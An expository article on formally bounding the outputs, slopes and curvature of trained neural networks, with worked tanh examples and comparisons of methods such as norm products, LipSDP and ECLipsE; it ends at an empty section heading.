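# Bounding the nonlinear behaviour of a trained neural network over its whole input space

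## What a bound on a trained network says

A feedforward neural network turns a list of numbers into one or more output numbers by passing them through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired values on a set of examples. In many engineering uses, the weights then stay fixed, and the equipment repeats the same arithmetic on every new reading.

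Bounding a trained network means proving limits on its output, or on how quickly its output changes, that hold for every input in a stated set, called the input domain. The domain is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. A box of real numbers contains infinitely many inputs and each test covers only one, so the proof has to use the network's formula as well as its outputs at chosen points.

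### The formula and its parts

Take n inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of p neurons. Zakrzewski, in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent that he filed in 1999 with aircraft fuel gauges in mind, gives the output in a form equivalent to this:

f(x) = c + Σᵢ vᵢ · γ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that hidden neuron i gives to input j, and bᵢ is its bias, a constant added to the sum. γ is the nonlinear activation function. The output weights vᵢ and the output bias c combine the p results into one number. In matrix form the network is f(x) = V Γ(Wx + b) + c, where Γ applies γ to each component separately.

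Deeper networks repeat the pattern in each layer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, compute layer i from the layer before it as z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾), where z⁽⁰⁾ = x and σ is the activation function. The whole network is then a composition of the layers' functions, each applied to the result of the one before. A network with several outputs can be treated here one output at a time, since each output is a function of its own.

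Four activation functions matter most for bounding.

| Function | Formula | Output | Slope | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | between −1 and 1 | at most 1, at z = 0 | smooth S, flat at both ends |
| sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | between 0 and 1 | at most 1/4, at z = 0 | the same S, shifted and stretched |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 or more, no upper limit | 0 on the left, 1 on the right | flat, then a straight ramp |
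| step | 0 if z < 0, otherwise 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 everywhere except at z = 0 | two flat pieces with a jump |

Both tanh and the sigmoid have an inflection point at zero, where the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. ReLU has a kink at zero, where its value is continuous but its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The step function has a discontinuity at zero, where its value jumps.

Weighted sums, tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU are all continuous. A composition of continuous functions is also continuous, because a small enough change in the input to one stage makes only a small change in the input to the next. The output of a tanh or ReLU network therefore has no jumps. Jumps can occur in a network with step neurons, or in a system that applies a threshold to the output of a continuous network.

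These formulas also contain nothing random. Zakrzewski argues that neural networks are reputed to be unpredictable because people confuse training, which can produce different weights on different runs, with operation at fixed weights, where the same input always gives the same output. His argument leaves out networks that keep learning while in service and recurrent networks, whose output also depends on earlier inputs. He seems plainly right about all other networks, but a deterministic function can still do something unwelcome at an input nobody has tried.

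### An example with two neurons

The function f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), on the input domain [−1, 1], is about the smallest network with interesting behaviour. It has one input and two hidden neurons, with hidden weights 2 and 1, output weights 1 and −1, and no biases. As x increases from zero, the first neuron rises faster than the second, so the output rises. Then the first neuron flattens out while the second is still rising, and the output falls.

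Calculus gives the exact range. The slope of tanh(x) is 1 − tanh²(x), so

f′(x) = 2(1 − tanh²(2x)) − (1 − tanh²(x)).

A continuous function on a closed interval reaches its largest value either at an end or, if it is smooth, at an interior point where the slope is zero. Write t for tanh(x). The double-angle rule tanh(2x) = 2t/(1 + t²) turns 1 − tanh²(2x) into ((1 − t²)/(1 + t²))². Setting f′(x) = 0 and dividing by 1 − t², which is never zero, leaves

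2(1 − t²) = (1 + t²)², or t⁴ + 4t² − 1 = 0.

The only positive solution for t² is √5 − 2, about 0.2361, so t is about ±0.4859 and x is about ±0.531. At the positive point, tanh(2x) is about 0.7862, and the output is about 0.7862 − 0.4859 = 0.3003. The output at x = 1 is only 0.2024, so the maximum is at the interior point. Because f(−x) = −f(x), the minimum is the negative of the maximum, and the true range is about [−0.300, 0.300].

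The steepest slope is easier to find. Since tanh(2x) is at least as far from zero as tanh(x), 1 − tanh²(2x) is never larger than 1 − tanh²(x). Replacing 1 − tanh²(x) with 1 − tanh²(2x) in the formula for f′ therefore gives f′(x) ≤ 1 − tanh²(2x) ≤ 1. Dropping the positive first term gives f′(x) > −(1 − tanh²(x)) ≥ −1. At x = 0 the slope is 2 − 1 = 1, so 1 is the steepest slope anywhere, and the network reaches it only there. Where the network's output decreases, the slope is much gentler, reaching a minimum of about −0.28 near x = ±0.94.

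This approach quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. With a hundred neurons and five inputs, the equations that set every slope to zero have no closed-form solution, and even a long list of numerical solutions might miss one. General methods instead compute bounds that may be wider than the true range but are certain to contain it.

### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose the example's output must stay between −0.25 and 0.25, and an engineer tests it at x = −1, 0 and 1. The outputs are −0.202, 0 and 0.202, so every test passes. But at x = 0.5 the output is 0.299, which violates the requirement.

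One more test would have caught that. But adding tests does not cure the problem in general, as another two-neuron network shows:

g(x) = ½ tanh(500(x − 0.53)) − ½ tanh(500(x − 0.57)).

The output of g is zero to twelve decimal places at every multiple of 0.1 from −1 to 1, but it is 1 at x = 0.55. A grid ten times finer would detect this bump, but a narrow enough bump, made with larger weights, would fall between the points of that grid too. Continuity doesn't rule out such bumps, since g is continuous. A bound on the network's slope would limit how much the output can change between grid points, but for g this bound must be at least about 250.

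The training objective does not exclude hidden weights of 500, even though they look contrived. Training usually minimises J = Σᵢ (f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − y⁽ⁱ⁾)², the sum of squared differences between actual and desired outputs at the training points. J depends only on the outputs at these points, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs there have the same J, even if one makes the output swing wildly between the points.

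Noise in the data makes such swings more likely. If sensor errors have scattered the training values around a smooth curve, a flexible enough network can overfit, bending sharply to pass through every value. Nabney, Paven and colleagues, in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, a joint project of Aston University and the ship-classification society Lloyd's Register, associate overfitting with complex models whose output may vary greatly between the training points. They describe two ordinary defences: checking the network on independent data, and regularisation, which builds a preference for smooth functions into the training. Both make a swing less likely, and independent data gives a fair picture of typical performance, but a narrow swing could still exist where there are no data points.

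The same paper also argues that, in more than one dimension, the usual distinction between interpolating inside the region of the training data and extrapolating outside it is hard to apply. It proposes instead that a network interpolates where training data are dense and extrapolates where they are sparse. By that measure, a box-shaped domain can contain a good deal of extrapolation, because fuel level, temperature and tilt may each stay within their usual limits while their combination is far from any training example. A bound over the box covers those combinations as well.

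Zakrzewski (2001) also cited overfitting as a concern in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*. He wanted to show, before a network went into flight software, that overtraining had left it with no undesirable behaviour. He kept the grid of tests and added limits on how fast the functions involved can grow between test points, so that the test results could be used in a proof. ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, make a similar distinction in *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), where statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

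### Four kinds of bound

A value bound is a pair of numbers M_lo and M_up such that M_lo ≤ f(x) ≤ M_up for every x in the input domain. It shows whether the output can ever leave the range that the equipment receiving it can accept. A controller's output outside that range can lock a robotic arm or command a car's throttle beyond its rated limits, as Dutta, Jha and colleagues point out in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*.

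Some value bound is nearly always available, but making it narrow enough to be useful is difficult. Each tanh neuron's output stays between −1 and 1, so the example network's output stays between −2 and 2 for any input. This bound is correct but almost seven times wider than the true range. Dutta and colleagues therefore make a tolerance δ part of the problem, requiring each end of the computed interval to lie within δ of the true minimum or maximum.

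Error bounds limit the difference between the network f and the function φ that it should reproduce, M_lo ≤ f(x) − φ(x) ≤ M_up. The engineering question is whether the network can replace φ. A value bound is not enough to answer this, because a network that always returned zero would stay within ±0.3 but would be a useless substitute for the example function.

The function a network must reproduce is often a look-up table, which stores values at grid points and has a rule for the inputs between them. Nabney and colleagues assessed a project to replace the interpolation in car-engine tables with a neural network. The tables typically divided each input into 16 bands. With five inputs, a full table needs 16⁵ entries, over a million, while a network with five inputs and 20 hidden neurons has 141 weights and biases. The table's advantage is that, under the usual interpolation rule, its output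 never leaves the range of the stored values around it, so an inspector can read bounds on the output from the entries, which isn't possible with a network's weights. Zakrzewski regards this as the only true difference between the two for a certifier, and concludes that once someone has proved the network's bounds, certifying it should be no harder than certifying the table.

Nabney and colleagues were less hopeful. They thought it was impractical in general to prove formally that a neural network application is correct, and that any assessment had to be statistical. Their disagreement with Zakrzewski is smaller than it looks. They were considering the whole application, which was developed from data because nobody could write an exact specification in advance. Zakrzewski starts from a table that everyone already trusts, and an error bound is only as good as the reference function φ it is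 measured against.

A slope bound limits how fast the output can change rather than what values it can take. The number K, or Lipschitz constant, satisfies |f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K‖v − z‖ for any two inputs v and z in the domain, where ‖v − z‖ is the distance between them. An engineer needs K to work out how far a sensor error can move the output. For the example network K = 1, so a reading that is wrong by 0.01 shifts the output by at most 0.01. For g the same error could shift the output by as much as 1, because the bump rises from almost zero to almost its full height within about that distance. A slope bound also limits how much the output at nearby inputs can differ from the output at a test point.

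A curvature bound limits how fast a network's slope can change, just as a slope bound limits how fast its value can change. It is a number K′ with ‖f′(v) − f′(z)‖ ≤ K′‖v − z‖, where f′ is the gradient, the list of slopes along each input variable. The bound helps determine how far from a test point the slope measured there remains accurate enough to use, which matters when approximating the network by straight lines or relying on its gain in a control loop. In the example, the slope changes fastest near x = ±0.30, at a rate of about 2.52, so over a distance of 0.01 it can change by at most 0.026. A ReLU network always has a slope bound, but it has no curvature bound across a kink because the slope jumps there.

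### Proofs, counterexamples and inconclusive answers

Most claims about a network have the form "for every x in the input domain, some property of f(x) holds", which *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a claim. It often searches for a counterexample, a single input that breaks the property, and proves the claim if it can show that none exists. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes the answers as 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run.

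Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the two properties people use to judge such programs. A method is sound if every claim it reports as proved is true. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and every refutation it reports is genuine. Given enough time, a method that is both sound and complete proves every true claim and refutes every false one.

For the example network, the claim that f(x) ≤ 0.5 on [−1, 1] is true, but a method that computes only the crude bound of 2 cannot prove it and has to return "inconclusive". This method is sound but incomplete. The claim that f(x) ≤ 0.25 is false. The engineer who tested −1, 0 and 1 and then declared it proved was using an unsound method, while a complete method would return a counterexample such as x = 0.5. Rounding can also make a bound unsound. The peak of f is 0.3003, so f(x) ≤ 0.300 is false and f(x) ≤ 0.301 is true, and anyone who publishes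 a bound has to round it outwards.

A method used to support a safety claim must be sound, because a false proof could put a faulty network into service, whereas an inconclusive answer only wastes time. Completeness is desirable but computationally demanding. Dutta and colleagues note that proving even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, and every known exact method for such problems can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Incomplete methods replace the network with a simpler approximation that encloses it, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang say they scale better for that reason.

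### One neighbourhood or the whole domain

Many published proofs cover far less than a whole input domain. They usually show local robustness, which means that every input within a radius ε of one reference input x receives the same classification as x. Interest in this property comes from cases like one that Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce, in which changing a single pixel of a dashboard photograph to green changed the network's classification from red traffic light to green.

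A bound proved near one input may not hold near another. In the example network, moving the input by up to 0.05 from x = 0.53 changes the output by less than 0.003, because the curve is almost flat at its peak. The same move from x = 0 can change the output by nearly 0.1. The first bound is correct, but someone who checked only that neighbourhood would underestimate how sensitive the network is elsewhere.

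ISO/IEC explain the preference for local claims by the ease of writing them down. Any correctly classified test image can serve as a reference, while a claim about all inputs requires someone to define which inputs are valid. For photographs that is hard, as a single pixel's brightness has no meaning by itself. Where each input is a physical quantity, as in aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can set limits variable by variable, and a claim over the whole box makes sense. (The standard's own term "bounded domain" means a set with finitely many members, such as all 8-bit images of a given size. A box of real numbers is not bounded in that sense.)

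The other reason is the amount of computation required, which depends on what the whole-domain claim is about. A value bound concerns one input at a time, and Dutta and colleagues report that their range estimation scaled from networks of 100 neurons to ones with over 6,000. Global robustness, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it, relates the outputs at several inputs, so a verifier has to reason about more than one copy of the network's computation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) considers a version that takes a classifier's confidence into account. It reports that existing verifiers for this version handle tens of neurons at most, while local tools handle thousands, and it presents a faster method. A slope bound is also a claim about pairs of inputs. If a slope bound K holds over the whole domain,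 then any two inputs within ε of each other have outputs within Kε of each other.

These guarantees hold only inside the box. Zakrzewski therefore requires the software either to rule out inputs beyond the limits or to move them to a nearby point inside before they reach the network, as look-up table software already does.

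## Limits on how steep and how curved the network can be

For the example network, f(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x), algebra gave the exact slope bound of 1. Methods that work for any network compute a bound from the weights. This bound is usually larger than the exact one, and on deep networks it can be a thousand or more times larger.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

Take two inputs v and z and follow the difference between them through the network. The biases cancel, so the weighted sums in the first layer differ by W⁽¹⁾(v − z). A matrix W lengthens a vector by at most a factor ‖W‖, its spectral norm, which equals its largest singular value. The activation function then changes each component by at most s times as much, where s is its greatest slope. The same two steps repeat in every later layer, except that the output layer has no activation function. With L weight matrices, the output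 therefore satisfies the slope bound

K = sᴸ⁻¹ · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖ · ‖W⁽²⁾‖ ⋯ ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖.

For tanh and ReLU, s is 1, so the bound is the product of the norms. For the sigmoid, s is 1/4, so each hidden layer divides the bound by four. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, extended this calculation to any function that software can differentiate automatically. Computing the norms takes little computation. The usual power method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction of greatest stretch. Its estimates approach the norm from below, so a proof must add a small margin to the estimate.

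In the example, the hidden weights (2, 1) have norm √5 and the output weights (1, −1) have norm √2. The product of the norms gives a bound of √10, or about 3.16, while the true value is 1.

With a single hidden layer, the chain rule gives a slightly tighter limit. The slope along input j is Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢⱼ γ′(·), a weighted sum of the neurons' slopes, so it never exceeds s · Σᵢ |vᵢ wᵢⱼ|. In the example, this limit is 2 + 1 = 3. The formula also gives a separate limit for each input, which is useful when a single distance would mix units, such as those of a temperature and a fuel level.

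Taking absolute values discards the minus sign between the two neurons. With the sign kept, the slope is 2σ₁ − σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the slopes of the two tanh functions. On [−1, 1], σ₁ lies between 0.071 and 1 and σ₂ between 0.420 and 1, so the slope is at most 2 − 0.420 = 1.58. This method is called interval arithmetic because it computes with ranges instead of single numbers. The bound is still too high because it combines the first neuron's slope at x = 0 with the second neuron's slope at x = ±1, and no single input produces both.

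### Why the product grows loose with depth

The norm product multiplies the worst-case stretch of every layer, so it is exact only if the vector each matrix stretches most leaves the activation function pointing in the direction the next matrix stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that this alignment is unlikely in an idealised network where each matrix stretches one random direction far more than all others. If the network is wide, each activation layer can pass on at most about 1/π of the stretch. Five weight matrices have four activation layers between them, so the product is too large by a factor of at least π⁴, or about 97.

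Scaman and Virmaux also trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer on 15,000 points of a synthetic function. With only two inputs, a grid search can find the steepest slope fairly reliably.

| Layers | Norm product | SeqLip bound | Steepest slope on the grid | Norm product ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
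| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The steepest slope grows less than threefold between 4 and 10 layers, while the norm product grows almost 600-fold. For the deepest network, a sensor error of 0.01 could shift the output by about 0.17 according to the grid. The norm product only guarantees a shift of less than 192, which is too loose to use in a safety argument.

SeqLip, their improved method, reduces the loss by searching for the worst combination of neuron slopes between each pair of neighbouring matrices. With 20 neurons in a layer, an exhaustive search covers about a million combinations. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search, which can miss the maximum, so its result is not a guaranteed upper bound. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) left SeqLip out of their comparisons in *ECLipsE* for this reason. On AlexNet, an early image classifier, the norm product was 3.62 × 10⁷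 and the greedy search gave 5.45 × 10⁶. Scaman and Virmaux could not tell whether either figure was close to the true value.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

The slope of a ReLU network with one hidden layer depends only on which neurons are active. For a given pattern of active neurons, the slope is the matrix M₂ diag(σ) M₁, where σ has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The exact slope bound is the largest norm of this matrix over all patterns that some input produces. A network with 100 hidden neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns.

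Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact slope bound is NP-hard even for this smallest kind of network. Their proof starts from the problem of maximising a sum of squares Σᵢ (hᵢ · σ)², where each component of σ lies between 0 and 1, which was already known to be NP-hard. They build weight matrices from the vectors hᵢ so that the maximum can be calculated from the network's exact slope bound. A fast method for every such network would therefore also solve the older problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

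This result concerns the worst case, and exact computation is often feasible for small networks. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists several exact methods, based on mixed-integer programming and on branch and bound, all of which take exponential time. Most other researchers look for an upper bound that is tighter than the norm product but still practical to compute.

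### Turning slope limits into quadratic constraints

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the best-known method of this kind. LipSDP replaces each activation function with the fact that the line joining any two points on its graph has a slope between α and β, which are 0 and 1 for tanh and ReLU. A bound that holds for every function with this property also holds for the network.

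If a neuron's weighted sum changes by a and its output changes by p, the slope limits α and β imply that (p − αa)(βa − p) ≥ 0. With limits of 0 and 1, this is p(a − p) ≥ 0. The inequality is quadratic in the changes, and so is the slope bound that the method has to prove, once both sides are squared.

The example network is small enough to write the whole proof out. Move the input by d. The two weighted sums change by 2d and d, and the neurons' outputs change by some amounts p and q that satisfy p(2d − p) ≥ 0 and q(d − q) ≥ 0. The network's output changes by p − q. Multiplying out shows that

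4d² − (p − q)² = 2·p(2d − p) + 4·q(d − q) + (2d − p − q)² + 2q².

Every term on the right is zero or positive, so (p − q)² is never more than 4d². The output therefore changes by at most twice the change in input, which proves K = 2.

The multipliers 2 and 4 make this proof work, and LipSDP finds such multipliers automatically. For a network with one hidden layer, hidden weights W, output weights V and slope limits 0 and 1, it looks for the smallest ρ, and a diagonal matrix T with no negative entries, for which

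M(ρ, T) = [ −ρI, WᵀT ; TW, VᵀV − 2T ]

has no positive eigenvalue. (The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks.) The slope bound is then √ρ. In the example, T has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and ρ is 4. Minimising a quantity under such an eigenvalue condition is a semidefinite program, or SDP, and solvers can find its global minimum.

No other multipliers would give a bound below 2 here, because the constraints also allow a network whose first neuron has slope 1 while its second is flat, and that network has slope 2. LipSDP also doesn't use the fact that x stays within [−1, 1], which let the interval calculation reach 1.58.

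For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues put the constraints of all layers into one large matrix. Their variant LipSDP-Neuron uses one multiplier per neuron, while LipSDP-Layer uses one per layer, which makes it faster but gives looser bounds. On classifiers for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images, they report bounds almost equal to the true Lipschitz constant.

A third variant, LipSDP-Network, adds constraints between pairs of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues presented it as the most accurate, but it is unsound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) keeps T diagonal to avoid the counterexamples that others had reported against this variant. For two ReLU neurons, the extra constraints imply that if both weighted sums rise by the same amount, both outputs must also rise by the same amount. But if one sum rises from −2 to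 −1 and the other from 1 to 2, the first output stays at zero while the second rises by 1. The published lemma overlooked that the two neurons apply the same function at different inputs. Older LipSDP figures may therefore be invalid if this variant produced them.

Computation time limits the valid variants. On a nine-core computer, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, and LipSDP-Layer took 473 seconds. The largest network that Fazlyab and colleagues timed had 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They split it into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds, which took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and about 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Multiplying loosens the overall bound at each join between pieces, as the norm product does at every layer.

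### Solving the problem one layer at a time

In a feedforward network each layer feeds only the next one, so LipSDP's large matrix has non-zero blocks only on its diagonal and directly beside it. A matrix of this form meets the eigenvalue condition exactly when every matrix in a sequence of smaller ones does, each computed from the one before. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE therefore solves one small SDP per layer and passes forward a single matrix that summarises the earlier layers. The decomposition is exact, but choosing each layer's multipliers by taking only the next layer into account makes the bound slightly looser. ECLipsE-Fast uses one multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula instead of solving an SDP.

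For n hidden layers of m neurons each, the computation required grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth multiplies LipSDP's computation by 16 but only doubles that of the other two. Xu and Sivaranjani ran all three on a laptop, using randomly generated ReLU networks with four inputs and one output.

| Network | Norm product | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
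|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers of 100 neurons | 0.346 | 0.276 in 789 s | 0.276 in 36 s | 0.310 in 0.07 s |
| 50 layers of 40 neurons | 260.8 | 137.0 in 499 s | 137.4 in 28 s | 191.7 in 0.04 s |
| 100 layers of 100 neurons | 95.3 | no result in 15 min | 57.7 in 189 s | 74.6 in 0.19 s |

The speedup is large, but the bounds are only modestly tighter than the norm product, by 20% to 47% for ECLipsE in these three cases. The true constants of these networks are unknown, so the table does not show how loose the bounds still are. Wide layers are harder still. ECLipsE did not finish within 30 minutes on 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in under 16 seconds, but its bound was only 9% below the norm product.

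*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) had already split LipSDP's large constraint into smaller ones, with an adjustable parameter meant to tighten the bound. Xu and Sivaranjani consider the method valid only when this parameter is zero, because other values have the same problem as LipSDP-Network.

*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods based on LipSDP generally still scale much worse than the norm product. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, and newer variants often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast. Computation time is no longer an obstacle for a control network with a few hundred neurons, but loose bounds can be, because all of these methods let every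 neuron take its steepest slope whatever the input.

### Bounds for small regions

Restricting the input to a small region restricts each neuron's weighted sum, which usually narrows the range of its slope. For inputs from 0.5 to 0.6, the interval calculation gives a range of −0.18 to 0.13 for the example network's slope, so 0.18 is a valid slope bound there. The true steepest slope there is 0.10. The bound for all of [−1, 1] cannot be below 1.

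Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, build this idea into the layer-by-layer method. The region is a ball with a given centre and radius. At each layer, the algorithm performs four steps:

1. It computes the value of every weighted sum at the centre of the ball.
2. It bounds how steeply each sum can change with the input, using the results from earlier layers, and multiplies by the radius. This gives a range for the sum.
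3. It reads the smallest and greatest slope of the activation function over that range.
4. It uses these narrower limits, which can differ from neuron to neuron, to choose the layer's multipliers.

For ReLU and similar functions, only one slope is possible if the input range does not include the kink. In a small enough ball, this is true for every neuron in a layer, so the whole layer is linear.

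Xu and Sivaranjani tested how much this helps on a randomly generated network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 neurons. They used leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where ReLU's slope is zero. The norm product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the steepness at the centre of the region was 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3125, the certified bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and came close to the steepness at the centre. That value is a lower limit on the region's true constant, so the bounds at small radii are close to the best possible. The bound from the most accurate version of the method dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and the bound from a faster version did so at 1/125.

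These gains apply to small regions. For large ones, Xu and Sivaranjani say the regional bound is close to the global one, and they recommend a global method because it takes less computation. One could bound the network over a whole box by covering the box with small regions and taking the largest regional bound. This is valid because the straight line between any two points in the box can be split into segments that each lie in one region. But covering the box [−1, 1]⁵ with balls of radius 1/25, using the largest cube that fits inside each ball, takes about 550 million balls. Regional bounds are practical for a whole domain only when the network has few inputs or when coarse regions are enough for most of the box.

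The method is better suited to classification around one image, because that needs only one region. If the best score exceeds the second-best by a margin m, and the vector of scores has slope bound K, every input closer to the image than m/(√2 K) gets the same classification. The √2 appears because the two scores can move towards each other. For an MNIST classifier trained to be smooth, the regional bounds gave an average guaranteed distance 6.14 times the distance obtained from the norm product of 236.

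### Bounding the curvature

A curvature bound follows from the second derivative in the same way as a slope bound follows from the first. For one hidden layer, differentiating the network's formula twice gives the matrix Σᵢ vᵢ γ″(·) wᵢwᵢᵀ, where wᵢ is the vector of input weights of neuron i. If |γ″| never exceeds h, the norm of this matrix is at most

K′ = h · Σᵢ |vᵢ| ‖wᵢ‖².

The second derivative of tanh(z) is −2t(1 − t²), where t = tanh(z). Its absolute value is largest where t² = 1/3, reaching 4/(3√3), or about 0.770. In the example network, the weights contribute 1 · 2² + 1 · 1² = 5, so |f″| ≤ 5 × 0.770 = 3.85. The true maximum is about 2.52. As before, accounting for signs gives a tighter bound. At any x, the second derivatives of the two tanh functions have the same sign and the output weights have opposite signs, so the two contributions partly cancel. The bound on the larger contribution,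 4 × 0.770 = 3.08, is therefore also a bound on |f″|.

The curvature formula squares the hidden weights, so making them all ten times larger multiplies the curvature bound by a hundred. The slope bound grows only by a factor of ten. For the network g from the previous section, whose hidden weights are 500, the formula gives a curvature bound of about 192,000. The formula does not apply to ReLU networks because the ReLU function has a kink.

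In a deep network, every layer adds curvature. A theorem in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) bounds the second derivatives of output i, for activation functions with |γ′| ≤ g and |γ″| ≤ h, by

K′ = h · Σ_I (r⁽ᴵ⁾)² · maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ⁽ᴵ⁾,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers I. The factor r⁽ᴵ⁾ limits how steeply the weighted sums in layer I change with the network's input, and it enters squared because a second derivative involves two changes of input. Sᵢⱼ⁽ᴵ⁾ limits how strongly output i responds to neuron j of that layer. The whole calculation takes little more than a few matrix products. In the example there is one hidden layer, with r² = 5 and a largest output weight of 1, and the theorem gives 3.85 again.

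Squaring r can make the curvature bound very loose for deep networks. If a norm product overestimates r by a factor of a thousand, that layer's contribution to the bound is a million times too large. These curvature bounds are most useful for networks with one or two hidden layers, which is also the size of many networks that replace look-up tables.

A tight enough curvature bound can guarantee more than a slope bound can. At the example's peak, x ≈ 0.531, the output is 0.300 and the slope is zero. If the output must stay above 0.25, the slope bound of 1 guarantees this for moves of up to 0.05. The curvature bound of 3.85 limits the fall after a move of r to ½ × 3.85 × r², which guarantees moves of up to 0.16. The true limit is about 0.22. At x = 0, the output is already changing at its steepest rate, so a curvature term would only make the estimate worse. *Compositional Curvature Bounds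 for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves the corresponding result for classifiers, that a small enough curvature certifies a larger distance than the slope bound does.

The same paper also reduces both kinds of bound by anchoring them at one input. An anchored slope bound at x limits |f(x + δ) − f(x)| for every δ, but it does not apply to pairs of inputs that do not include x. Unlike a regional bound, it applies at any distance from x. For tanh, the anchored slope bound at 2 is below 0.582, instead of the global bound of 1, because any path from that flat part of the curve to the steep middle includes some gentle slope.

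### Networks with a built-in limit

Designers who control the training can avoid most of these calculations by building the slope bound into the network. If every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and every activation function has slope at most 1, then the norm product is at most 1, whatever else changes during training. Multiplying the output by a constant K changes the bound to K. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review ten years of such designs and point out that a guarantee then takes no more computation than running the network once. For a classifier with K = 1 whose two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the guaranteed distance is 0.7/√2, or about 0.49.

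The norm product can also be much tighter for these networks than for ordinary ones. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. These matrices stretch no direction more than another, so the bound is not loosened by a mismatch between the directions that successive layers stretch most. Any remaining looseness comes from the activation functions, so some designs use functions such as MaxMin and GroupSort, which rearrange the values in a layer instead of flattening them. LipSDP's original constraints do not cover these functions, but *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) adds constraints that do.

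Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, write that this approach had struggled with large models, training efficiency and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their design combines orthogonal matrices with an activation function of slope at most 1, and they trained versions with one to two billion parameters. They measure certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change smaller than ε alters the answer. On ImageNet with ε = 1, LipNeXt improved on earlier networks with built-in limits by up to 8%. On three smaller image collections, they report the best results so far in both certified and ordinary accuracy. These comparisons are with other certified methods, so they don't measure how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

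A milder approach penalises steepness during training without forbidding it. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two MNIST classifiers with the same three hidden layers of 128 neurons, one normally and one with a penalty on the size of its derivatives. Both reached at least 98% accuracy, but the penalised network had smaller certified slope bounds for every size of region, and fewer attacks on it succeeded. When Fazlyab and colleagues strengthened two robust training methods on small MNIST networks, however, accuracy fell along with the slope constant. A penalty alone does not guarantee a limit on steepness, so a bound must still be computed after training.

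No network design can avoid all of the error that a slope limit causes. Suppose a reference function rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1. A network with K = 1 can rise by only 0.1 over that distance, so it must be wrong by at least 0.45 at one end or the other. A network that replaces a look-up table therefore needs a limit at least as high as the steepest slope between neighbouring entries, less whatever the permitted error allows. The engineer can calculate that slope from the table before training.

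The remaining drawbacks depend on how the designer enforces the limit. The example network has a true slope bound of 1, but its weights have a norm product of 3.16, so a rule capping the norm product at 1 would exclude them. Training would then have to produce the same function with other weights, possibly using more neurons, or the fit would be worse.

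## From a grid of test points to a guarantee between them

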